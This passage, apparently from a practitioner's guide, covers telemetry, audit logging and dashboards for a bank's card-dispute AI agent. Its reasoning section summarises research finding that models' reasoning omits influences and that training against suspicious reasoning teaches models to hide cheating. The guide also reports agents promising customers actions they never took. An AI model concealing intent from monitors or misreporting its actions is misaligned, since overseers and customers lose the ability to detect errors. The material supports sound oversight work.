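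These two metrics have standard fields for the operation, provider and model, but none for the agent. If six agents use the same model, their figures merge unless the bank adds each agent's name. The bank could also separate them by calculating metrics from the spans. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, describes an OpenTelemetry component that calculates the rate, error count and duration of calls to each tool from spans. Tool spans have no standard field for the agent either, so the bank would have to copy the name from the outer span.

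OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines a separate event, `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, for evaluating whether the agent was right. It records the name of the test, a score, a label such as "pass" or "fail" and, ideally, an explanation. The event attaches to the span being evaluated or refers to the model's response by its ID.

For example, an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's outputs, might check the letter in the $620 dispute. If the letter promised $260, the event could contain the test name `letter_amount`, the label "fail" and an explanation giving both amounts. An error type on the event would mean the evaluation had broken down, so the bank could count ungraded letters separately from those that passed.

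The event has no field for who or what gave the score. A bank should add the judge model and its version, or the human reviewer's role, because a stricter grader can make an unchanged agent look worse. The meaning of the score also depends on the test. OpenTelemetry notes that a 1 could mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another.

### Tools behind the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside software and data. The agent's side of the connection is called the client, and the program that offers the tools is called the server. The bank might put `read_transactions` on an MCP server that several agents share.

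OpenTelemetry has MCP fields for the method, the session, the protocol version and the address of a resource. For the tool's name, it reuses the existing field `gen_ai.tool.name`. According to OpenObserve, a bank should avoid `mcp.tool.name`, which looks plausible but is not part of the conventions. The resource address needs careful handling because it can reveal where data is stored, as in one of OpenTelemetry's examples, `postgres://database/customers/schema`.

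An agent's operator can usually see which tools the model picked, but the work inside the server is harder to follow. To link that work to the tool call, the client has to send the trace's identity with the request. In the Model Context Protocol's documentation, this goes in the message's `_meta` field, under the keys `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. `traceparent` identifies the trace and the calling span, so the database query that the server runs for `read_transactions` can appear beneath the tool call that caused it.

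The exact spelling of the keys matters. If one team added a prefix that another team's software did not recognize, the server's spans would form a separate trace, and an investigator would have to match them to the run by time. The documentation lists the keys partly because teams might otherwise interpret them differently.

The `baggage` key carries extra values from one system to the next, so a bank could use it to send the case identifier to every server. The bank would need to remove anything confidential before sending a request to a vendor. Google Cloud lists products, including the databases BigQuery and Cloud SQL, whose hosted MCP servers can already add a span for a tool call to the trace if the application passes the trace context in `_meta`.

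MCP can also cause double counting, because the agent's software may create an `execute_tool` span for a call that separate MCP software also records. If that call posted a credit, a dashboard that counted both records would show two credits where the ledger had one.

### What the bank must add

The conventions serve any industry, so they have no fields for a card dispute or a credit limit. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, which lists all the GenAI fields, includes a field for the name of the prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) but none for its version. A bank would have to add at least the following fields, preferably with its own prefix so the names don't clash with new official ones.

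| Field | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| `bank.customer.id` | `C-7F31` (a substitute for the real number) | Nobody can find all the runs that affected one customer |
| `bank.case.id` | `D-20417` | Separate runs on the same dispute look unrelated |
| `bank.user.id` | `E-1182` | The trace doesn't show who started the run |
| `bank.authority` | `approval AP-3308, $620` | An approved credit looks the same as an unauthorized one |
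| `bank.purpose_version` | `5` | The bank may judge an old run by new rules |
| `bank.prompt_version` | `2026-11-03` | A change of instructions looks like a change in the model |
| `bank.risk_tier` | `2` | Reports mix minor tools with agents that move money |
| `bank.amount_at_stake` | `620.00` | A $12 dispute and a $12,000 dispute count equally |

A case identifier can link records from separate conversations. If the customer who received two unauthorized $400 credits had contacted the bank twice, the credits might be recorded in two traces with different conversation identifiers, and only a shared case identifier would connect them.

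User identity and delegated authority are easy to confuse. The user is the person or system that started the run. Delegated authority is the permission under which the agent acts, including its source and limits. An employee may be allowed to open a dispute but not to approve a $620 credit. A trace containing only the employee's identifier would make it look as if the employee had authorized the credit, while one containing only the agent's login would not identify any person.

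With these fields, the `issue_credit` span in the sample trace could look like this:

```
gen_ai.operation.name         execute_tool
gen_ai.tool.name              issue_credit
gen_ai.tool.call.id           call_0193
gen_ai.tool.call.arguments    {"account": "A-55D2", "amount": 620.00}
gen_ai.tool.call.result       {"status": "posted", "ledger_ref": "L-88213"}
bank.case.id                  D-20417
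bank.user.id                  E-1182
bank.authority                approval AP-3308, $620
bank.purpose_version          5
```

The ledger reference in the result is particularly useful, because it lets an auditor go straight from the agent's record to the payment.

A bank should record the risk tier and the amount when a run begins, so that software that decides which traces to keep can use them from the start. It should also record the version of the purpose statement at that point. If the bank lowers a limit on Wednesday, reviewers can then still see that a credit from Tuesday was within the rules that applied at the time.

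### The status of the conventions

Published accounts disagree about whether the GenAI conventions are stable. Business Tech Navigator, a technology site, describes them as stabilized in June 2026. It also lists a field called `gen_ai.tool.status`, which is not in the project's own list. OpenObserve treats the core fields as stable enough for permanent dashboards.

The project's own pages don't support either claim. In April 2026, they marked every `gen_ai` field as Development and only general fields, such as `error.type` and `server.address`, as Stable. On 5 May, OpenTelemetry (2026) created a separate repository (an online store for the project's files) for the GenAI conventions. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* then directed readers there and stated that the project no longer maintained the old page. By 28 November, the official list marked all the GenAI fields as moved, without giving their stability.

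Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the conventions moved to a new repository in June, and that on 21 August the repository still marked them as Development and had no official release. Perhaps Business Tech Navigator mistook the move for a stable release. The evidence suggests the conventions are still in Development, but little of it dates from after August, so a bank should check the repository before it commits to a version.

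Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the changes by version. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and 1.38 added the evaluation event. Version 1.39 added MCP, and 1.40 added the retrieval span. Version 1.41 added reasoning tokens and required the tool's name in the names of tool spans. A dashboard that searched for `gen_ai.system` would miss data from software that had switched to the new name.

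Two agents in the same bank may also use different versions of the OpenTelemetry conventions. Under OpenTelemetry's guidance, software that follows version 1.36 or earlier should keep the old field names by default and offer the newer ones through a setting. This protects existing dashboards, but updating the software doesn't necessarily switch it to the newer names.

The bank doesn't need to wait, because it can translate incoming names into its own fixed vocabulary before the data reaches the dashboard. It can also record which version each agent used. Then, when OpenTelemetry renames a field, the bank changes one translation rule instead of every indicator.

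### Where to record from

The sample trace came from the agent framework, the software that sends requests to the model and runs the tools. A bank can also record events at a tool gateway, in the operating system and in the system of record. Every tool call passes through the tool gateway, a checkpoint outside the agent where the bank can log, limit or refuse the call. The system of record is the bank's authoritative store for a fact, such as the ledger for a payment.

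The framework gives the fullest account of a run, with the customer's complaint, the model's replies, the order of the steps and the case they belong to. But the record comes from the same software the bank wants to monitor, so a single fault can damage both the run and the record. The framework also can't confirm what happened after a call left it. If `issue_credit` returned "posted" but the ledger later rejected the entry, the trace would still show a success.

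A gateway records the actual request sent to the bank's tools, including its arguments, and can act on it. In the Lopez case, it could compare the account in the call with the account in the dispute and refuse the call before the agent saw any transactions. To do that, it would need to get the case identifier from a source the agent couldn't alter. A gateway doesn't normally have the model's messages, so it can't show why the agent chose an account. It also misses any call that goes around it, so it records every tool call only if the bank has closed the other routes.

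Banks can record an agent's activity at a lower level, through the operating system. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this with eBPF, a Linux feature that lets small programs observe events inside the system without changes to the application. The tool reads the agent's exchanges with the language model at the point where the encryption software handles them as plain text. It separately records what the agent's processes do, such as starting programs and opening files. It then links the two streams, and a second language model analyses the result.

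Zheng and colleagues report that AgentSight adds less than 3% overhead. In their case studies, it detected a prompt injection and found an agent wasting resources in a loop. The cases involved coding agents, which constantly run commands and open files. A card-dispute agent mostly sends requests to other systems, so the bank would learn less about its ordinary work. The method would still help reveal an agent process that connected directly to a customer database, bypassing both the framework and the gateway. But it gives the monitoring tool access to decrypted customer data, which the bank must also protect.

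The system of record provides the strongest evidence of results. If the ledger contains a $620 credit, the bank issued it, whatever the trace contains. Cao and colleagues found agents that told customers they would take an action but never made the tool call. A bank could find such cases by looking for letters that promise a credit and have no matching ledger entry. But the ledger doesn't contain the agent's reasons or its earlier failed attempts. Access logs may not help either if all 20,000 weekly runs share one login, because they would show that "the agent" opened Maria Lopez's file but not which run opened it.

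When a vendor hosts the agent, the bank may see only one `invoke_agent` span for its request, with nothing about the steps inside. OpenTelemetry allows for this by distinguishing calls to remote agent services from calls to agents that run inside the bank's own application. The bank also can't install an operating-system monitor on the vendor's computers, so it has to rely on its own gateway and records, along with whatever the vendor agrees to export.

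| Recording point | Best evidence of | Main gap | If a vendor hosts the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | The steps in a run and the text behind them | Calls outside the framework; final effects | Only what the vendor exports |
| Tool gateway | Requests, arguments and refusals | The model's messages; calls that bypass it | Works if the agent must use it to reach the bank's tools |
| Operating system | Processes, files and hidden connections | The business meaning of an action | Usually unavailable |
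| System of record | Payments, letters and changes to accounts | Reasons and earlier failed attempts | Works for the bank's own systems |

For an agent that moves money, the framework and the gateway seem the best pair to start with, because each covers much of what the other misses and the bank can compare both with its existing ledger. If the vendor's agent can act only on the vendor's own systems, the gateway has nothing to record and the bank will depend mainly on the contract for evidence, so it should settle what evidence the vendor will provide before it signs.

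### What recorded reasoning is worth

Many language models generate reasoning text before they answer or call a tool. In the $620 dispute, this text might read: "The shop charged the card twice on the same day. The amount is over the limit, so I need approval." The text may not be the real explanation for the decision, though it looks like one that a bank could give an examiner.

Reasoning text calls for caution because it can leave out something that changed the model's answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints about the answer to test questions. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old and the questions had nothing to do with banking, so the percentages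 don't transfer.

Reasoning text is still useful for detection. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that a monitor with access to a model's reasoning caught more cheating on coding tasks than one that saw only its actions and outputs. It also found that training a model against suspicious reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions while still cheating. How much a monitor can learn from reasoning text therefore depends on the model and its training, and may fall with a new version. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that monitorability, broadly how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, had declined in GPT-6 Astra.

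The bank may not receive the full text of the model's reasoning, because some suppliers return only a summary or nothing. The conventions have a field for the number of reasoning tokens, `gen_ai.usage.reasoning.output_tokens`, but this count shows only how much reasoning the model generated.

If an agent's reasoning mentions one account and its tool call contains another, the tool call is the evidence of what the agent did. The mismatch is worth recording because it may help an engineer find the fault. A bank can reasonably use suspicious reasoning to choose runs for review, but innocent-looking reasoning shouldn't exempt a run from the other checks. Sending the reasoning to a customer as the reason for a refusal would be even riskier, since it may omit the actual cause.

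## Making the record complete, trustworthy and lawful to keep

A bank can define every field it needs and still have no evidence of the Lopez error. The agent may be unregistered, the run may have left no trace, the bank may have discarded the trace to save money, or someone may have altered it. Most remedies involve keeping more data, much of it about customers, so the bank also has to decide how much text to keep.

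### Agents missing from the inventory

Departments often start using agents before the central risk team knows about them. FINOS's *Governance as Code* calls this "shadow AI". FINOS, the Fintech Open Source Foundation, is an industry body whose members publish shared software and guidance for financial firms.

New Relic, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 278 IT and engineering staff in financial services for its 2026 Observability Forecast. The business site Under30CEO reports that 22% of the firms run agents with no monitoring, and New Relic's own summary, printed below its older release *$1.8 Million Per Hour*, gives the same figure. *Announcing the 2026 Observability Forecast* (Young, 2026) gives the share across all industries as a quarter. Under30CEO also reports that 38% of the financial services firms monitor their agentic systems, compared with 44% in the wider survey.

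If the 22% and the 38% don't overlap, more than a third of the financial firms known to have agents run them unmonitored. New Relic benefits from an alarming figure, but the survey could also understate the problem. Respondents can't report agents they don't know about, and a firm that monitors one agent out of ten might count as monitoring its agents.

A bank can make its own count from network logs, which show connections to language model suppliers, and from the suppliers' invoices. Suppose its inventory lists 19 agents. The bank finds 18 agents in the network logs and 16 in the invoices, and 12 of them appear in both, so it has found 22 in all. If the inventory lists 17 of those, its coverage is 17/22, or 77%. The other two agents in the inventory may have been retired, or may connect by a route that nobody monitors.

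The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many agents both searches missed. The network logs showed 12 of the 16 billed agents, or 75%. If the 18 agents in the logs are also 75% of all agents, the true total is 18/0.75, or 24, which leaves two still to find. This assumes that the two searches miss agents independently, which is doubtful. An agent inside a vendor's product runs on the vendor's computers and comes with the subscription, so both searches are likely to miss it. The bank would have to look for those agents in contracts, product announcements and logins to its own systems.

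Completing the record mainly takes staff time. A connection to a model supplier doesn't show whether a program is an agent or just summarizes documents, so someone has to ask its owner.

### Runs that left no trace

For a registered agent, the ledger provides an independent check on the traces. The bank takes every credit posted under the agent's login and looks in the traces for a tool call with the same ledger reference. The matched share is the fraction of these credits that have a match. If the card-dispute agent posted 12,000 credits in a week and the bank matched 11,940, the share would be 99.5%.

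The 60 unmatched credits matter more than the percentage. If they all date from the same ten minutes, the telemetry service probably failed. If they are scattered through the week and each is just under $500, an employee may be using the agent's login to issue credits. The bank should also look for traces of credits with no ledger entry, which may mean that a customer never received promised money.

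If the trace doesn't include the ledger reference, the bank has to match on account, amount and time, and it could confuse two $84 credits to the same customer.

Ledger matching misses any run that moved no money. If the agent had opened the wrong Maria Lopez's file and then stopped, the ledger would have nothing to match. The bank can also compare calls to `read_transactions` with the customer database's access log, and letters with the mailing system. If the case system numbers every run in sequence, a jump from 7,311 to 7,313 shows that the trace for run 7,312 is missing.

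### Sampling and rare events

Many companies keep only a random sample of their traces, because monitoring services often charge by volume. A 1% sample of the card-dispute agent's work would contain 200 runs a week, which is enough for a rough picture of common behaviour but nearly useless for rare events. If the true escalation rate were 8%, for example, the weekly estimate would usually fall between 4% and 12%.

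Suppose something goes wrong in one run out of 10,000, or about twice a week. The bank discards each trace with a probability of 0.99, so the chance that it keeps at least one of the two is:

```
1 - 0.99^2 = 0.0199, or about 2%
```

Over a year, with 104 such events, the chance of recording at least one is about 65%. The bank would therefore have roughly a one-in-three chance of ending the year with no example of the fault.

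Choosing traces by outcome works much better. The collecting software holds a run's spans until the run ends, then applies rules to decide whether to keep them. The bank might keep every run with an error, a refused tool call, an escalation or a mismatched account, plus a random 5% of the rest. The random sample matters because the rules only catch problems that somebody anticipated.

The software can't make this choice at the start of a run. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that should be available when a span begins, so that sampling software can use them. For a tool call, the list contains only the operation name, which is `execute_tool` whether the agent opens the right account or the wrong one. Waiting for the outcome takes memory and some care with settings. One widely used collector waits 30 seconds by default. The run with the $620 credit lasted 25 minutes, so with that setting the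 collector would have decided long before the agent issued the credit.

Choosing which traces to keep by outcome also distorts averages. If the rules select 2,000 of the week's 20,000 runs and the bank keeps 5% of the remaining 18,000, it has 2,900 traces. Problem runs make up 69% of those traces but only 10% of all runs. To correct for this, the bank has to count each ordinary trace 20 times.

Complaints usually arrive too late for any of these rules to take them into account. For an agent of this size, the bank can avoid most of these problems by keeping the metadata (everything except the text of messages and tool results) for every run and sampling only the text, after allowing time for complaints. The same rules need to govern the metadata and text stores. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, software that supports separate storage of text should pass the text on even when sampling discards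 the span. A bank that overlooks this could keep a customer's letter with no trace to show which run it came from.

### Altered records

People with a reason to hide a mistake may have access to the log that recorded it. For example, an engineer could delete the traces of a faulty release. FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability* distinguishes records that are hard to alter from records in which a third party can detect an alteration. A bank needs both, and they require different techniques.

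Write-once storage makes records hard to alter by blocking changes and deletions until a set date. But if a customer's card security code gets into the log, the bank can't remove it until then. It is safer to put only metadata in write-once storage and keep the logged text elsewhere.

A hash chain makes alterations detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short value of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same value. Each record's hash includes the one before it:

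```
hash 1 = H(record 1)
hash 2 = H(record 2 + hash 1)
hash 3 = H(record 3 + hash 2)
```

If someone changes $620 to $420 in record 1, its hash changes, and so does every later hash. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for 200,000 spans a week take up 6.4 megabytes.

An insider who controls the whole log could rewrite it and recalculate its chain of hashes. To prevent this, the bank can copy the latest hash every hour to a system that the log's administrators can't change. The insider could then hide changes only to records made since the last copy. FINOS recommends similar techniques, including signed segments of the log and copies of hashes in a public log that accepts only additions.

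FINOS argues that a log that only its operator can vouch for formally satisfies the AI Act's logging article but weakens the article's purpose. The article doesn't mention hash chains, so this argument supports them as good practice, not as a legal requirement. They take so few resources that a bank hardly needs a legal reason to use them. However, a hash chain can't reveal a record that was false or missing from the start, so it doesn't replace reconciliation with the ledger.

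Separate credentials reduce the number of people who could tamper with the log. The agent's software should be able to add records but not read, change or delete them, and the team that builds the agent shouldn't administer the log. FINOS also advises monitoring for attempts to modify audit records.

A record can show events in the wrong order if the computers that timed them had clocks that disagreed. In the $620 dispute, the employee's approval ended 5.4 seconds before the agent called `issue_credit`. If the approval time came from one computer and the credit time from another whose clock was six seconds slow, the credit would appear to come first, and a compliant run would look like a violation. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 requires financial firms to synchronize their systems' clocks to a documented, reliable source. Recording the approval's reference number with the credit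 also helps, because it links the two without relying on timestamps.

### Full text or metadata only

The hardest choice is whether to keep the prompts, messages and tool results. Metadata could show that the agent opened the wrong Maria Lopez's file, if the bank recorded whether the accounts matched, but not why. The customer's letter may have given no account number, leaving the agent to search by name, or the search may have listed the right person second. Each cause needs a different fix, and running the case again may not reproduce the error.

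However, a full record of the Lopez run would copy the error, putting three months of a stranger's spending in a log that engineers without access to the customer database might be able to read. Customers also type card numbers into complaints, and tool calls may include passwords or access keys that a thief could use.

FINOS sets out four tiers of logging for different levels of risk. The last column below applies them to the Lopez run.

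| Tier | What the bank keeps | FINOS's suggested use | What it would show about the Lopez run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Basic security events and a written reason for keeping so little | Low-stakes work that people oversee | Nothing about the file |
| 1 | Prompts, data flows, tool calls and outcomes | Moderate-stakes work and testing | The wrong account, and enough to try the case again |
| 2 | Tier 1, plus reasoning generated before each tool call | Customer-facing decisions and regulated activities | The agent's stated reason for choosing the account |
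| 3 | Tier 2, plus full context, tamper-evident logs and live monitoring | High-risk transactions and fully autonomous systems | The same, with evidence that nobody altered it |

The card-dispute agent belongs in at least Tier 2 because it decides customers' disputes, and its authority to move money is an argument for Tier 3. FINOS acknowledges that the upper tiers cost more because the model has to generate extra text, and that a bank can't fully reach Tier 3 if its supplier hides the model's reasoning. Stated reasoning can omit the real cause of a decision, so a bank that is short of money would probably do better to spend it on tamper-evident logs of what the agent did than on more explanations from the agent.

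An older entry, FINOS's *AI System Observability*, is more cautious about content. It recommends recording complete user inputs only where this is permissible and necessary, and accepts cleaned summaries of the data that systems exchange. A bank can follow both entries by keeping full text but removing what it doesn't need.

### Reducing what the text exposes

Redaction software removes sensitive details before text is stored. The code that sends text to the separate store is a good place to run it, because OpenTelemetry's conventions let that code modify messages first. No redaction software catches everything. If 1,000 complaints a week contained a card number and the software caught 97% of them, 30 a week would still enter the log.

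Redaction can also destroy evidence. If the software replaced every account number with the word "ACCOUNT", the agent's two calls to `read_transactions` in the Lopez case would look identical. Tokenized identifiers avoid this by giving each account its own consistent substitute, such as A-55D2. (These substitutes are unrelated to the tokens that language models read.) An investigator can then see that the accounts differ without seeing either number.

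The substitutes should be random or depend on a secret key. A plain hash of the account number isn't enough, because a ten-digit number has only ten billion values, and someone with a good graphics card could hash them all in minutes.

Sometimes the bank doesn't need to keep a copy. The transactions the agent read are already in the ledger, so the trace could contain only their reference numbers and a hash of the tool's full result. To reconstruct the run, an investigator would fetch the transactions again and compare the new result's hash with the stored one. If the tool had garbled the data, the hashes would differ, but the bank would no longer have the garbled version the agent saw.

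Access to the remaining text needs its own limits. An investigator could open the text for one case at a time, for a stated reason and a limited period, and the bank would log each visit. Without these limits, an employee curious about a neighbour's spending could look up the transactions in the trace store without opening a false dispute.

### Privacy law

In the United States, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act and its rules require banks to protect customer information, dispose of it properly and limit its disclosure to outside companies. They set no specific retention period for traces. According to National Law Review, the OCC recognizes in its framework for examiners that AI tools may retain or reproduce customer information, or use it in ways that conflict with a bank's privacy policies. Storing prompts creates some of the same risks, especially if an outside monitoring company hosts them.

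The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to hold only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and only for as long as it needs it. The regulation still applies when a bank replaces customer identifiers with tokens, because the data remains personal if the bank can link the tokens back to customers. Customers can ask for a copy of their data and, in some cases, for its erasure, but a bank can refuse to erase records that another law requires it to keep.

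These requests are harder to answer after a mistake like the one in the Lopez case. The trace is filed under the customer who complained, but it also contains the other Maria Lopez's data. To find that data, the bank needs an index of every account a run opened, not just the one in dispute.

PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, applies through contracts rather than statute. It requires companies to make full card numbers unreadable wherever they store them, including in logs, and generally forbids them to keep the security code after authorization. A trace store that records complaints word for word could easily break both rules.

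### How much storage each choice needs

The estimates below assume 20,000 runs a week, ten spans per run and 2 kilobytes of metadata per span. The full-text estimates assume that each run has 24,000 input tokens at four bytes each, plus 24 kilobytes of model replies and separately recorded tool results. The last row assumes that 8,000 customers a week each upload a 2-megabyte photo of a receipt.

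| What the bank keeps | Per week | Over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | 0.4 GB | 42 GB |
| Metadata and full text | 2.8 GB | 291 GB |
| Metadata, full text and photos | 18.8 GB | 1,955 GB |

Full text takes seven times as much space as metadata alone, but neither amount is large. Basic cloud storage costs roughly two cents per gigabyte per month, so the 291 gigabytes would cost less than $10 a month. Storing each message once, rather than with every model call, would cut the weekly total for metadata and text to about 0.9 gigabytes. The photos need the most space, but they are already in the case file, so the trace can refer to them there.

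Surveys of telemetry costs give a very different impression. IT-Online's *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents* (2026) reports that 57% of 2,050 IT and engineering staff surveyed for Splunk, Cisco's monitoring business, said telemetry cost more than the infrastructure it monitored. In Splunk's *2026 The State of Observability in Financial Services*, 62% of respondents had experienced surprise telemetry costs. Splunk sells products meant to control these costs, but the figures are plausible because monitoring services charge for processing and fast searches as well as storage, and a bank's other systems produce far more telemetry than one agent does.

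Tiered storage keeps recent records where staff can search them quickly and moves older ones to cheaper, slower storage. For the card-dispute agent, the bank might keep metadata for two years, with the most recent 90 days in the fast store. It could delete each run's redacted text after 90 days, unless the run involved a complaint, an error or an open investigation, or was part of a small random sample. Before adopting this schedule, the bank would have to confirm that its case files contain the other evidence that consumer law requires.

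For this agent, privacy is therefore a better reason than storage costs to limit the text. The bank also needs to be able to turn off automatic deletion. National Law Review advises banks to evaluate whether they can preserve prompts and activity logs during an incident. A 90-day deletion schedule could destroy evidence while lawyers are still deciding what to ask for.

### What to demand of vendors

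If a vendor runs the agent, the bank needs the vendor's cooperation for most of this. National Law Review says the OCC's framework addresses visibility into agents that vendors operate, and suggests that banks consider adding a separate AI addendum to their contracts. The addendum could cover permitted uses, the vendor's own AI suppliers, incident reports, audit rights and any use of customer data to train models. Its limits on training should also cover telemetry, which may contain the same customer data.

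A contractual right to "logs" is too vague, because the vendor could satisfy it with a monthly count of runs. The contract should specify the fields, the format, the maximum delay and what happens to the records when the contract ends. The fields should include the bank's own case identifier, because without it the bank can't match the vendor's records to its ledger. Before signing, the bank could ask for the export of one test run and check whether it can tell from it whose file the agent opened.

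Notice of model changes should cover more than the model's name. FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (2026) warns that a supplier can change a model's behaviour through hidden instructions, default settings or the way it runs the model. The record's field for the model that answered might not show any of these changes. A bank can ask the supplier for a fixed version and for advance notice of any change to the model, its instructions, its tools or its settings. FINOS adds that outputs can still vary with a fixed version, so this term only reduces surprises.

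Mayer Brown recommends that the contract and the bank's inventory describe the same permitted use, and that the bank treat each agent a vendor deploys as a separate use case. The firm also suggests that the parties may limit the bank's remedies for actions outside an agent's authority to material breaches, but that the vendor should still report the others. A single lookup of the wrong file might not justify a claim, but 20 a week would be a pattern, and the bank would learn of it only if the vendor reported each one.

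Audit rights let the bank check those reports. The bank needs the right to choose some runs itself, ask for the underlying records and compare them with its own, because an auditor's general certificate of the vendor's security wouldn't show whether the vendor's logs of this agent are complete. In the EU, DORA requires contracts for technology services that support critical or important functions to include rights of access, inspection and audit. American banks mostly have to negotiate for these rights.

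A small bank may lack the bargaining power to get these terms from a large vendor. It can still reduce its dependence on the vendor's records by giving the agent fewer permissions. If the agent only drafts letters and proposes credits, and bank staff send the letters and post the credits, the most important actions will be in the bank's own records.

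## Building the dashboard: indicators, thresholds and readers

Even reliable records are spread across several systems. The trace of the $620 dispute contains the agent's tool calls, the case system holds the customer's language and the final decision, and a complaint may reach a third system weeks later. To build a dashboard, the bank has to join these records, define what it counts, decide which readings require action and show the results to people with different jobs.

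### From spans to runs

The simplest base for a dashboard is a table with one row per run. Software condenses each run's ten or so spans into facts such as the number of tool calls, the accounts the agent opened and the total it credited, then adds information from other systems.

| Added information | Source | How the bank matches it to the run |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, provider and risk tier | Agent inventory | Agent name and date of the run |
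| Disputed account, customer's language, decision | Case system | Case identifier |
| Credits and later reversals | Ledger | Ledger reference |
| Complaints | Complaints system | Case identifier, or customer and date |
| Losses and compensation | Operational-loss records | Case identifier |

The bank should condense the spans into one record per run before it adds other data, such as losses. Otherwise, if a run with three tool calls costs the bank $84, the software could attach the loss to each call and the dashboard would show a total of $252. Similarly, if a customer contacts the bank twice about one dispute, one complaint would match two runs and could be counted twice. It is therefore better to count complaints and losses per dispute.

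Matching a run to the right version of the agent is hard. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that traditional model inventories are designed for models whose inputs and workings the bank knows at registration, and for occasional manual updates. An agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, the documents it searches and the software that coordinates them. As these change, an inventory entry reading "card-dispute agent, model A" could cover several systems within a month.

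One solution is to give each run a configuration number that changes whenever the bank or its supplier changes the model, prompt, tools, documents or purpose statement. The bank can then compare runs before and after each change. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), a paper on financial applications of language models, also recommends logging when a system switches to a fallback. If the card-dispute agent used a weaker backup model for one busy afternoon, those runs would need their own configuration number so that the bank could see why the week's results got worse.

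Most complaints about last week's runs haven't arrived yet, so a chart of complaints by run date always seems to improve in the latest weeks. The bank can avoid this by counting only complaints that arrive within 28 days of a run and leaving out runs less than 28 days old.

Once the rows are complete, the bank can group them by agent, configuration, tool and customer segment. Without this grouping, a single figure for refused tool calls, for example, would combine failed attempts to read a file with failed attempts to move money.

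### Defining an indicator

Two analysts who count "wrong files" may get different totals unless the bank has defined the term in writing. The template below defines an indicator for the error in the Lopez case.

| Part of the definition | Wrong-account reads |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To find runs in which the agent opens a file unrelated to the dispute |
| Numerator | Runs with at least one successful `read_transactions` call for an account other than the disputed one |
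| Denominator | Runs with at least one successful `read_transactions` call and a record of both account numbers |
| Exclusions | Calls that use an old card number for the disputed account |
| Unknowns | Runs with a missing account number, which the dashboard counts separately |
| Data source | Tool gateway for the requested account; case system for the disputed account |
| Period | Monday to Sunday, with the reading ready by noon on Monday |
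| Breakdown | Configuration, customer's language, type of dispute |
| Owner | Head of card operations |
| Threshold | Zero, because line 2 of the purpose statement forbids these reads |
| Response | An analyst examines each case within one working day |
| Version | 2, from 2 November 2026 |

The dashboard might typically show wrong reads in 20 of 19,900 runs, or 0.10%, with another 100 runs unknown. If the bank treated unknown runs as compliant, a telemetry failure would make the agent look better. For example, losing half the gateway's records would cut the number of wrong reads the bank found from about 20 to 10, and the rate among 20,000 runs from 0.10% to 0.05%.

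The exclusion is for customers who have had a card replaced. Without it, the program would compare the old card number with the new one and report a breach in a run where the agent did nothing wrong.

A bank should choose owners according to who can fix the problem and who needs to stay independent. Arize AI's *AI governance in banking* assigns programmed checks to engineers in the business, LLM judges to a central platform team, and checks of an agent's whole path to the platform and model-risk teams. It assigns human review, including approval of important releases, to the risk function and internal audit. Arize sells evaluation software and names no bank that divides the work this way. Most of this is sensible, but an audit department that helped approve a release would later have to audit its own decision.

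### A core set of indicators

There is no standard list of indicators for a bank's agents. The closest thing to an official starting point comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops and 87 papers. They divide monitoring into six categories:

- Functionality: whether the system still works as intended.
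- Operations: whether its infrastructure provides a consistent service.
- Human factors: whether its outputs are good and people can understand it.
- Security: where it is vulnerable to attack and misuse.
- Compliance: whether it follows laws, standards and other rules.
- Large-scale impacts: whether its wider effects help people flourish.

These categories are general enough for any AI system, so a bank has to adapt them. None specifically covers whether the bank's records are complete, and the last is much broader than the harm a wrong credit does to one customer. The fifteen indicators below are for the card-dispute agent, and their groups are closer to the bank's own questions. Later sections explain the methods behind distance from reference, new tool sequences and suspected misuse.

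| Group | Indicator | Formula | Data source | What a rise may mean | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Unregistered agents | Agents missing from the inventory ÷ all agents the bank finds | Network logs, invoices, inventory | Departments deploy agents without telling the risk team | A better search that finds old agents |
| Coverage | Unmatched credits | Credits under the agent's login with no matching tool call ÷ all such credits | Ledger, tool gateway | Someone else uses the login, or the telemetry has failed | Late records |
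| Quality | Wrong outcomes | Reviewed runs with a wrong decision ÷ reviewed runs | Human review of a random sample | The agent decides less accurately | Harder disputes; stricter reviewers |
| Quality | Unkept promises | Letters promising a credit that is not in the ledger after two days ÷ letters promising a credit | Mailing system, ledger | The agent skips calls to `issue_credit` | Slow posting over a holiday |
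| Behaviour | Tool calls per run | Tool calls ÷ runs | Traces | Loops or needless lookups | More complex disputes; a new procedure |
| Behaviour | Distance from reference | Difference between this week's pattern of actions and the approved pattern | Traces | Drift | Seasonal disputes; a planned change |
| Behaviour | New tool sequences | Runs with an order of tool calls absent from the reference period ÷ runs | Traces | Unexpected tool actions | A new tool; rare but legitimate disputes |
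| Authority | Wrong-account reads | Runs that open an unrelated account ÷ runs the bank can check | Tool gateway, case system | The agent confuses customers | A replaced card; a typing error in the case |
| Authority | Unapproved credits | Disputes credited above $500 without prior approval ÷ disputes credited | Ledger, approval records | The agent splits or repeats credits | An approval filed under the wrong case |
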